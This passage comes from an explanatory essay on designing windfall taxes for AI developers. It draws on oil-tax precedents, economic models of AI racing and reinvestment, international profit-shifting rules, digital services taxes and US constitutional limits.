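where P is the selling price, B a base price that rose with inflation, and r the tax rate. According to Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*, the base price for most existing wells was $12.81 in 1980, and the average world price was $32.37. A large company selling at that price would have owed 70% of the difference, or $13.69 a barrel.

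Congress tried to tax rent, the income beyond what companies needed to make production worthwhile. Companies had drilled the older wells expecting to sell at the controlled price, so a higher price would bring little extra oil from them. A higher price might persuade companies to look for new oil, so Congress taxed newly discovered oil at a lower rate, which was down to 22.5% by the time the tax ended.

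The revenue forecasts were wrong mainly because forecasters expected oil prices to keep rising. Some expected $50 to $60 a barrel or more by 1985, but in the summer of 1986 the price fell to just over $10. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation had projected that the tax would raise $52.5 billion in 1987, but it raised $15 million. Taxing only the part of the price above a threshold magnifies such errors. A 20% fall from the 1980 average price would have cut the taxable part by a third. Companies could also deduct the tax from their ordinary taxable income, so the Treasury's net gain over the whole period was only about $38 billion.

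The Congressional Research Service estimated that the 1980 windfall profit tax on crude oil reduced American oil production by between 1.2% and 4.8% from 1980 to 1986. (The report's summary gives 8.0% as the upper figure, which its detailed estimates do not support.) The agency calculated this range rather than measuring it, multiplying the fall in the price that producers received by 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, three guesses at how strongly production responds to price. Tax Notes' *CRS Finds That Windfall Profit Tax on Crude Is 'No Cash Cow'* reports another estimate from the same agency, of 3% to 6%. The US Department of Energy's *The Windfall Profit Tax* also concluded that the tax deterred investment. Still, the likely alternative in 1980 was continued price controls, which the Congressional Research Service thought would have distorted the industry more.

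Congress repealed the tax in 1988, partly because it required a lot of paperwork and by then raised almost no money. There were about a million oil producers, including landowners with a small share in a well, and government auditors called it "perhaps the largest and most complex tax ever levied on a U.S. industry". An AI windfall tax with a high threshold might have only a dozen taxpayers.

Britain's 1997 tax was entirely retroactive. A new Labour government thought that its Conservative predecessors had sold the electricity, water and other utilities too cheaply. It valued each company at nine times its average annual profit in the first four years after the sale, and took 23% of the amount by which this value exceeded the sale price. A company that had sold for £1 billion and then earned £200 million a year would have owed 23% of £800 million, or £184 million. Because the profits were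 already in the companies' accounts, the yield was easy to predict and no company could reduce its bill by investing less. Any harm to investment would have come from investors' fear of another such tax, which is hard to measure.

### A levy that kept changing

The Energy Profits Levy, which Britain introduced in May 2022 after oil and gas prices rose, is a better guide to the effects of a windfall tax that lasts for years. The levy raised the tax on oil and gas producers' profits from 40% to 65%, then to 75% in January 2023 and 78% in November 2024. Successive governments also postponed its end date from December 2025 to March 2028, then to March 2029 and then to March 2030.

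British oil companies can deduct the cost of a new well immediately, which gives a company with enough profit to deduct it from much the same protection as a Brown tax. The protection works only if the tax rate stays the same. The table shows a well that costs £100 million and later brings in £150 million. For simplicity, it leaves out the levy's extra allowances for investment.

| Tax rate when drilling | Tax rate when selling | Cost after tax relief | Income after tax | Gain or loss |
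|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | £60 million | £90 million | £30 million |
| 75% | 75% | £25 million | £37.5 million | £12.5 million |
| 40% | 75% | £60 million | £37.5 million | −£22.5 million |

In the first two cases, investors earn 50% on their own money, as they would without any tax. In the third, the tax increase makes a profitable well lose money. Investors who drilled while the tax rate was 78% and sold after the levy ended would do extremely well, but they would count on that only if they trusted the end date.

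LSE's *Institute responds to potential premature removal of energy profits levy* notes that oil producers in Norway face the same 78% marginal rate. Norway has long had high petroleum taxes, and since 2022 most of the tax has worked much like a Brown tax, with immediate deductions and cash refunds for losses. Companies still invest there, which suggests that stability and the treatment of losses may matter more to investment than the rate.

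The levy's revenue figures in the comparison above come from *Offshore Industry* (Tomlinson, 2025), a Treasury minister's answer to a parliamentary question. An answer eight months earlier, in Parallel Parliament's *Energy*, forecast £10.8 billion for the five years to 2029–30. The later forecast was over a fifth lower, even though it covered an extra year. Receipts were £2.9 billion in 2024–25, according to HMRC's *Government revenues from oil and gas production September 2025* (2025), and about £2.5 billion the following year, according to the accounting firm RSM UK's *Higher oil price drives hike in fuel duty revenues* (2026).

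A new price spike in 2026 did not immediately reverse the decline. Oil reached $95 a barrel in the second quarter, according to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), but levy receipts in July were £762 million, down from £928 million a year earlier. RSM UK's *Energy profit levy revenues show year-on-year decrease despite oil price hikes* (2026) attributes the fall to limits on new licences and the high taxes themselves.

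The oil and gas industry has complained for years that the levy reduces investment and jobs, but the UK government has kept it (Bloomberg Tax, *UK Keeps Oil and Gas Windfall Tax in Blow to Industry*, 2025). The third row of the table makes the complaint plausible, but North Sea production was falling long before 2022, so the levy's own effect is hard to isolate.

The European Union's solidarity contribution applied to oil, gas, coal and refining companies. A company that averaged €1 billion in profit from 2018 to 2021 and made €5 billion in 2022 owed at least 33% of the €3.8 billion above 120% of its average, or about €1.25 billion. Governments adopted the rule in October 2022 and could apply it to the whole of that year, so it was partly retroactive. ExxonMobil challenged it in court that December and warned that it would discourage investment. Member states could tax profits from 2022,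 2023 or both, and some used equivalent taxes of their own, so the total yield is hard to compare with the forecast.

### Heavy losses first, profits later

The EU formula would be harsh on AI companies because it compares a company's profit with its average profit in an earlier period, when many AI developers lost money. The formula treated a negative average as zero, so every dollar of such a developer's first profit would count as a windfall.

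A hypothetical developer loses $20 billion a year for five years and then earns $50 billion, $70 billion and $100 billion, for a total profit of $120 billion over the eight years. The table compares the EU formula, a 50% resource rent tax with a set return of 10%, and a 50% Brown tax. A minus sign means the state pays the company.

| Tax | Years 1–5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
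| EU formula, 33% | Nothing | $16.5 billion | $23.1 billion | $33 billion | $72.6 billion |
| Resource rent tax, 50% | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | $37.5 billion | $37.5 billion |
| Brown tax, 50% | −$50 billion | $25 billion | $35 billion | $50 billion | $60 billion |

The EU formula has the lowest rate but takes 60% of the company's total profit, and it starts to collect when the company is still $100 billion short of breaking even. The resource rent tax is much better for investors, but voters would see a company earn $120 billion over two years and pay none of this tax. A legislature under pressure to tax AI quickly would probably find that hard to accept.

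AI also has no close equivalent of existing oil wells, which Congress could tax heavily in 1980 because the oil was already there. An AI developer's existing models lose much of their value as soon as a rival releases a better one, so most of its future profit depends on models it has not yet built. Data centres last longer, but their owners have to keep replacing the chips.

Reinvestment can delay the tax further. If the developer has a surplus of $100 billion in year 9 and spends it all on equipment that it can deduct at once, it has no taxable profit. A state with a 50% tax gives up $50 billion that year. If the equipment eventually brings in $150 billion, the state collects $75 billion, so it may gain from waiting. But the state collects nothing from the investment if the equipment becomes worthless, and nothing while the developer reinvests everything.

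Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, take this to its extreme. They imagine AI systems that run companies by themselves and reinvest most of the surplus, leaving little profit or human consumption to tax. In their formal model of this case, an AI entity owns all the capital and people live on the tax revenue. The best tax rate is

τ = 1 − β

where β is the weight people give to next year's consumption relative to this year's. If β is 0.96, the government should take 4% of the entity's remaining capital and output each year, after the entity has spent what it wants on its own goals. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less capital to grow. With a different assumption about how willing people are to wait, the best rate rises to about 11%. Korinek and Lockwood suggest adding a windfall tax for returns above a set threshold.

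### Windfall clauses, token taxes and the national debt

For the nearer future, Korinek and Lockwood mostly prefer taxes on consumption. They judge each proposed AI tax by whether it falls on something people consume or something businesses use to produce. They approve of taxing chatbot subscriptions or the tokens a household uses, as long as businesses are exempt, because these are consumption taxes. A tax on computing hardware or robots falls on productive investment, so they would mostly leave it for the distant future in which AI systems own the capital.

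They see taxes on rent as a useful addition. Their model also covers governments that cannot tell rent from the normal return and must tax both at the same rate. If such a government cannot raise consumption taxes any further, the best tax rate on capital is higher when some of the income is rent, because taxing rent does no harm. An imperfect windfall tax could therefore still be worth having, though the case for it is weaker if much of what looks like rent is really a reward for risk.

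Korinek and Lockwood view windfall clauses, which are voluntary promises to donate extreme profits, as a kind of insurance. The promises cost little if AI progress stalls and pay out if AI transforms the economy, without any new tax. Korinek and Lockwood do not model the clauses formally or estimate how much they would raise. Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, though Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

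Tax Policy Center analysts agree that a tax on a true windfall does not reduce investment, but they doubt that any tax aimed at AI would help the federal budget much. They cite a study by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, which starts from an official projection that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056. In the study's scenarios, faster growth from AI lowers the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points, so debt still rises as a share of GDP.

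The largest reduction comes in a scenario where workers lose their jobs and the gains go to the rich. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary income rates, the debt would fall below its current share of GDP. The analysts therefore recommend higher taxes on capital income in general.

A windfall tax could pay for retraining or a modest dividend without much reducing the national debt, which is a demanding standard to judge it by. But scepticism about how much it would raise seems right. To raise 1% of GDP in a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's, a 50% tax would need $600 billion of profit above its threshold every year. Even if AI companies eventually earned that much, the revenue would be hard to forecast. If a company expected to make $80 billion in profit made $60 billion instead, a tax on profit above $50 billion would raise two-thirds less than planned.

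### Would developers race less for a smaller prize?

Less investment in AI might have some benefit. Developers competing for an enormous prize may neglect safety to win it, and a tax would make the prize smaller. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a similar idea, in which companies promise to give away part of the prize.

In the model, each company chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the company with the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every company with nothing. Losing to a rival is usually less bad, and a number called enmity, e, measures how bad it is relative to a disaster. If e is 0.5, a company considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster.

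The leader chooses the highest safety level that does not tempt the second company to overtake it. If the companies know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, this level is

s = Δ ÷ e

with a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The second company could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it almost a 20% chance of enjoying the prize. If it accepts second place, it has a 40% chance of an outcome worth half as much. The two options are worth the same, so it has no reason to overtake.

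Now suppose the winner must give away half of the prize, and the companies don't value what the money pays for. Both of the second company's options are then worth half as much, so the leader's safety level stays at 0.4 and the smaller prize does not slow the race.

The result changes if companies care about the causes that receive the money. If they value a donated dollar at 60 cents, winning and losing differ less, and the safety level rises to 0.64. For two companies in a moderately dangerous race, Bova and colleagues find that both would be better off promising to donate the whole prize if they value a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. Companies also have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. However, the model assumes that the promise takes effect only if every competitor signs.

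Shareholders might value medical research they helped choose at 60 cents on the dollar, but would probably value general government spending much less. O'Keefe and colleagues expect taxes to do less good per dollar than the best charities. A foreign competitor would have even less reason to care how another country spent the money. On these assumptions, a tax would do little to make the race safer.

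In the model, the losing company benefits only from what the winner keeps or gives away. If second place instead brings profits of its own, a windfall tax with a threshold could increase safety in a way that the model's promise does not, by taking part of the winner's profit and leaving the runner-up's alone. Suppose second place is worth half as much as first and falls below the threshold, and the tax takes 30% of the winner's prize. By the same reasoning, the tax raises the safety level from 0.4 to 0.7, even if the companies consider the tax money wasted. But if the second company would not have to pay the tax after winning, for example because it is abroad, it is as tempted to overtake as before, and the leader's safety level stays at 0.4.

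Real developers also race by spending money, which the model leaves out. In a standard economic model of a contest, two companies compete for a $100 billion prize, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. Each spends $25 billion. A 50% tax on the prize, with no deduction for costs, reduces each company's spending to $12.5 billion. A 50% Brown tax leaves it at $25 billion, because the state takes half of the prize but also pays half of the costs. To slow the race, a windfall tax would therefore have to discourage investment, in harmless AI projects as well as dangerous ones.

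## Which country collects and how firms could avoid the tax

AI companies sell across borders, so which country can collect a windfall tax depends on where the law says their profit arises. Suppose a customer in France pays $1.20 for an AI subscription. Twenty cents is value-added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption that the seller passes to the French government. The other dollar goes to an Irish subsidiary of a Californian developer, because the subsidiary owns the patents and other rights to the model.

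The Irish subsidiary spends 40 cents on data centres, pays its parent 20 cents for research and pays a French affiliate 10 cents for marketing. It keeps 30 cents as profit, while the parent and the French affiliate make small profits on their fees.

| Country | Profit it can tax | Tax rate | Tax collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 cent on marketing | 25% | 0.25 cents |
| United States | 2 cents on research | 21% | 0.42 cents |
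| Ireland | 30 cents on the model | 15% | 4.5 cents |

France collects almost no tax on the company's profit. Tax Foundation explains that multinationals generally pay corporate income tax where they produce, regardless of where their customers live. France collects far more in VAT, but the customer bears most of it, and a business customer could usually reclaim it.

The United States also taxes the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, at an effective 12.6% since the start of 2026. It gives credit for 90% of the foreign tax they pay, which in this case reduces the US tax to zero. If the parent had kept the patents in California, it would have owed about 14% on the 30 cents, a reduced rate for income from foreign customers. So the developer currently saves nothing by choosing Ireland.

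A windfall tax could change that. If the United States took 50% of the extraordinary profit recorded there, keeping the patents in California would cost the developer another 15 cents of every dollar it earns in France.

### Moving patents, sales and headquarters

A company that sells patents to a foreign subsidiary must charge what an independent buyer would pay. Nobody knows that price for an unfinished AI model. If the parent sells the rights for $2 billion and the model later earns $20 billion, most of the gain arises abroad. American law lets the tax authority revise the price afterwards, but that can take many years. Facebook moved rights to Ireland in 2010 at a value of about $6 billion, and the government argued for a figure several times higher. In 2025, a court set the value at just under $8 billion.

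*A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, by the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on AI's economic effects, puts governments' losses from profit shifting at $100 billion to $240 billion a year. It also cites research that found multinationals shift offshore about 40% of the profits they earn outside their home countries, but it overstates this finding by applying the share to all corporate profits worldwide.

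Companies can also shift profit through sales to foreign affiliates. A developer might sell model access to a Singapore affiliate for $60, and the affiliate might charge customers $100. Only the $60 counts as American revenue, unless the law adds the affiliates' receipts together, as the Sanders bill does.

Congress could defeat both methods by taxing the parent on the whole group's worldwide profit. Public ownership of shares in the parent would also carry a claim on Irish and Singaporean profits, which a tax on domestic profit alone would miss.

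The remaining way to avoid the tax is to replace the American parent company with a foreign one. In an *inversion*, a company merges with a foreign one, which becomes the new parent. Current law treats that parent as American if the old company's shareholders own at least 80% of it. The U.S. Senate bill would lower this threshold to just over 50% for AI companies. It would also treat the new parent as American if the group's management stayed mainly in the United States along with at least 25% of its staff, pay, assets or income.

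Suppose a developer worth $700 billion merges with an Irish company worth $300 billion, and the developer's shareholders get 70% of the new parent company. Current law would treat the parent as foreign, with some penalties, but the bill would treat it as American. If the developer merged with a larger company and its shareholders got only 40%, the bill would still treat the new parent as American as long as the executives worked in California. The bill makes an exception for a group with substantial business in the new country, which existing regulations generally define as having a quarter of its staff, pay, assets and income there.

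Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive AI companies offshore. The inversion rule addresses this fairly well for existing companies, but it doesn't stop founders from starting in Toronto to avoid losing half of their company.

The bill taxes "any corporation or partnership" above its threshold, so it might cover a Canadian company anyway. But the inversion rule would then be largely unnecessary, which suggests the bill's drafters were thinking of American companies. The Treasury would also struggle to force a company in Toronto or Beijing to issue it shares, though it could perhaps threaten the company's access to American customers.

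### The 15% minimum and the American exemption

More than 140 countries have backed a minimum tax plan by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Under the plan, multinationals with at least €750 million in annual revenue would pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate. If a subsidiary earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%, the parent company's country can collect the missing $100 million. If it doesn't, other countries where the group operates can.

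The Windfall Trust notes that in January 2026 the OECD brokered a deal exempting American multinationals from the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned outside their borders. Ireland can still apply its own 15% minimum to an American company's Irish subsidiary, which is why the dollar from France produced 4.5 cents of Irish tax rather than 3.75 cents at Ireland's usual 12.5% rate.

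The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it averages profits and taxes across countries. A company that pays 5% on $1 billion in one country and 25% on $1 billion in another has paid 15% overall, so it owes nothing more. A proposal published by Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, would apply a strong minimum country by country. It would also charge a higher top rate to roughly the largest 2% of corporations and change the tax base to better target excess profits. Brookings projects that the whole package, including other reforms, would raise about $4 trillion from 2030 to 2039.

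A 15% minimum tax does little to protect a 50% windfall tax, because a company that moves profit from California to Ireland still pays Ireland's 15% but avoids the entire windfall tax.

### Digital services taxes and the threat of tariffs

Several countries now tax the revenue that large digital companies earn from local users instead of waiting for a share of their profits. France charges 3% to groups whose covered services bring in more than €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France. Britain charges 2%, with a worldwide threshold of £500 million, and exempts the first £25 million of British revenue.

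The French tax has a notch. A group with €100 million of covered French revenue owes nothing if it is just below the worldwide threshold and €3 million if it is just above it. The jump is small because the rate is only 3%.

Digital services taxes like France's would miss much of the AI industry. According to the Tax Foundation, the French tax covers targeted advertising and digital interfaces that let users deal with one another. An ordinary chatbot subscription seems to be neither, though revenue from targeted advertisements in a chatbot could be taxable.

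Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria together collected about $3.6 billion from digital services taxes in 2025, according to *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026), a report by CCIA, an American technology trade group that opposes the taxes. Italy removed its threshold for domestic revenue in 2025, while Turkey is cutting its rate from 7.5% to 2.5% in two steps. Poland has proposed a tax that would start at €1 billion of worldwide revenue and let companies subtract the corporate income tax they owe.

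The thresholds are one reason for American anger. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* says the French tax applies to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, but to few if any French companies besides the advertising firm Criteo. In 2021 the United States and five European countries agreed to a truce while they negotiated a replacement, but the truce has lapsed.

On 26 June 2026, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax, regardless of its trade deals. It was unclear how he would do this, according to Binkley (2026) in *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports*. The Supreme Court had struck down his earlier tariffs under emergency powers in February, and their replacement can last only 150 days, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026).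 Section 301 of the Trade Act is a more durable route, allowing tariffs after an investigation. The US trade representative had already drafted possible Section 301 actions, according to Hubacker (2026) in *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*.

Even a doubtful tariff threat can be effective when the exports at risk are worth far more than the tax raises. France's tax raised about $875 million in 2025, while the country sells the United States roughly $60 billion of goods a year. On 27 October, French deputies rejected two amendments that would have raised the rate to 15%, with higher thresholds, and brought in about €4 billion more a year, according to Musset's *Les géants du numérique ne seront pas davantage taxés* (2026). They may have had reasons besides the tariff threat.

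That evening they did vote to make multinationals pay corporate income tax on their real activity in France, wherever their headquarters are. According to LCP's *Budget 2027* (2026), the measure was unlikely to survive in the final budget.

A French windfall tax on AI would probably provoke the same reaction, because a threshold high enough to apply only to the richest developers would apply mostly to American ones.

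### Amount A

The OECD's proposed replacement for digital services taxes, called Amount A, also has a threshold, but it divides profit instead of taxing sales. It would cover groups with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10%. The countries where customers live could then tax a quarter of the profit above that margin:

A = 0.25 × max(0, P − 0.1 × R)

P is the group's worldwide profit and R is its revenue. A developer with €40 billion in revenue and €12 billion in profit has €8 billion in profit above the 10% margin, and its customers' countries can tax a quarter of that, or €2 billion. If a tenth of its sales are in France, France can tax €200 million, which raises €50 million at a 25% tax rate.

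A developer that loses money, or has a profit margin below 10%, would share none of its profit. This avoids a problem with digital services taxes, which charge unprofitable companies as much as profitable ones with the same revenue. The design uses revenue to decide which companies to tax and profit to decide how much, the combination that also worked best for a domestic windfall tax.

Amount A has never come into force. In July, the accounting firm KPMG (2026) described the negotiations as stalled. The 2023 draft treaty can take effect only if countries holding 600 of the 999 points ratify it. The United States has 486, so the other countries cannot reach 600 without it. Congress's tax staff estimated that Amount A would cost the federal government $1.4 billion, well under 1% of its yearly corporate tax revenue, so American resistance is probably more about who has the right to tax these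 companies than about the money.

Countries are also negotiating a tax convention at the United Nations, with a protocol on cross-border services, and aim to finish in 2027. The United States left those talks in February 2025.

### A higher floor for the largest companies

The Windfall Trust wants to build on both OECD plans with what it calls a progressive global corporate tax, though it sets out no brackets. The proposal would raise the global minimum rate from 15% to perhaps 25%, and the customer countries' share of profit above the 10% margin from 25% to 30%, 40% or even 50%. Smaller companies would still pay national rates, which average about 20% in OECD countries, so the largest companies would pay more.

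The tax would be progressive mainly in that it applies to large companies. The current minimum tax covers any multinational with at least €750 million in revenue, so unless the rules changed, a supermarket chain with a 3% profit margin would face the same 25% minimum rate as an AI developer with a 60% margin. The Windfall Trust says the increases should apply to the most profitable global companies, but it gives no profit threshold.

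Its two changes would also benefit different countries. A higher minimum rate would mostly help the country where a company records its profit, because that country can collect the top-up itself. Ireland would gain more from it than Kenya. Only the second change would give taxing rights to the countries where customers are. This would change the total tax if the countries' rates differ, although the Windfall Trust says the total would stay the same. For example, moving €1 billion of profit from Ireland, taxed at 15%, to France, taxed at 25%, would raise the total by €100 million.

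The Windfall Trust's "ballpark estimate" is that a 25% minimum tax would raise at least $400 billion a year in extra revenue. That assumes most large economies take part, including the United States, which has just secured an exemption from a 15% minimum. The Windfall Trust admits that the plan has little chance for now, but says governments could adopt it after an AI-driven recession or another upheaval.

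### What countries without AI developers would get

A national windfall tax would give other countries no direct revenue, even if their workers lost jobs to the taxed companies' products. Another Windfall Trust report, cited by Bloomberg Government, estimated that job losses could cut tax revenue in developed countries by 15% in the worst case.

A more radical reform, proposed in PERI's *International Tax Justice for a Democratic Economy*, would treat each multinational as a single company and use a formula to divide all its profit among countries. The formula could use sales, staff, assets or a mixture. The table compares the approaches for the developer with €40 billion in sales and €12 billion in profit. It makes 10% of its sales in France and 0.1% in Kenya, which taxes profit at 30%.

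| Rule | France collects | Kenya collects |
|---|---|---|
| American windfall tax | Nothing | Nothing |
| Amount A | €50 million | €0.6 million |
| Amount A with a 50% share | €100 million | €1.2 million |
| All profit divided by sales | €300 million | €3.6 million |
| VAT, if every customer is a consumer | €800 million | €6.4 million |

Customer-based rules raise little for countries whose people cannot afford much AI. Of these rules, VAT raises the most for both France, which charges 20%, and Kenya, which charges 16%, and about 170 countries already have one. But local customers bear most of the tax, so it transfers little of the developer's windfall. If the United States instead divided $50 billion of windfall tax equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $6, and Kenya would get roughly $350 million in total. Congress would have to be unusually willing to give tax revenue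 to other countries.

A country can also bargain over what AI companies need from it. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne proposes a national fund that would take a share of the gains when public assets such as infrastructure and data help create private value. Another 315 data-centre projects have applied for grid connections in Britain, which gives the government leverage. Bargaining works best before a data centre opens, but that is also when the developer can most easily choose another country.

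### Whether the tax would favour foreign models

A tax on American developers alone would leave their foreign competitors with more money to spend on chips and research. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each earn $60 billion, and the American one owes 50% of everything above $20 billion. The American developer would keep $40 billion and the Chinese one $60 billion, unless the tax let the American developer deduct what it reinvests.

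A tax on profits would not necessarily make American models more expensive, because the price that earns a company the most before the tax usually earns it the most afterwards too. But a tax on revenue can turn a low-margin sale into a loss, and if only American companies paid it, foreign competitors would win those sales.

Congress could avoid this by charging the levy on all sales to American customers, by domestic and foreign companies alike, and exempting exports. The European Union already requires foreign companies to collect VAT on digital services they sell to its consumers. Taxing a foreign developer's profit is harder, since the American tax authority would need to know its costs worldwide. Either approach would also be awkward for the United States, which threatens other countries for taxing foreign companies based on where their customers live.

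### What the US Constitution allows

A cash tax on AI profits has a secure legal basis. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, but the Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from this rule. Even before the amendment, the Supreme Court upheld a tax on corporate profits in 1911, as an excise on doing business as a corporation. During the Second World War, Congress taxed excess profits at up to 95%.

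The Sanders bill is much more vulnerable because a company would owe half of its shares even if it had no income. If the courts considered that a direct tax, it would have to be divided among the states by population, which would be unworkable in practice. Mississippi, with about 0.9% of the population and almost no AI companies, would have to supply roughly $60 billion of a $7 trillion fund.

The bill therefore describes the tax as an excise on "systemically important AI activity". Opponents could reply that the activity only triggers the tax, while the amount depends on who owns the company. Scholars have long disagreed about how far the rule on direct taxes extends. Bruce Ackerman argues for a narrow reading, partly because the rule came from a compromise over slavery. Erik Jensen argues that the rule is a real limit on Congress and covers much more than taxes on land and people.

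In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on Americans' shares of profits that foreign companies had earned but not paid out. It left open whether Congress can tax a gain as income before someone has realised it, for example by selling an asset. Four justices indicated that Congress cannot, and the majority said its ruling did not address taxes on holdings or wealth.

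A second objection is based on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Taxes are normally not takings, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that this remains true when the government collects them in property instead of money. They cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, and they regard shares as another thing of value that a taxpayer can hand over.

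The oyster case is a weaker precedent than it looks. It concerned a state law, so the federal rule on direct taxes did not apply, and the law also allowed payment in money. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it required growers to surrender. The Court distinguished the oyster case partly because wild oysters had originally belonged to Maryland.

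The bill would halve each owner's stake in the company and share of the votes. Its defenders could answer that it takes nobody's existing shares, since the company issues new ones. If a court ordered compensation at market value, the government would have to pay trillions of dollars for the fund.

OpenAI's offer of 5% would avoid the takings problem because the company would give up the shares voluntarily. Bearer-Friend and Polcz object that a later administration could undo such a deal. Congress could also let companies choose between handing over shares and paying their value in cash. That would weaken the takings objection, though few AI developers could afford the cash. The courts would still have to decide whether a tax on half of a company's value is a direct tax.
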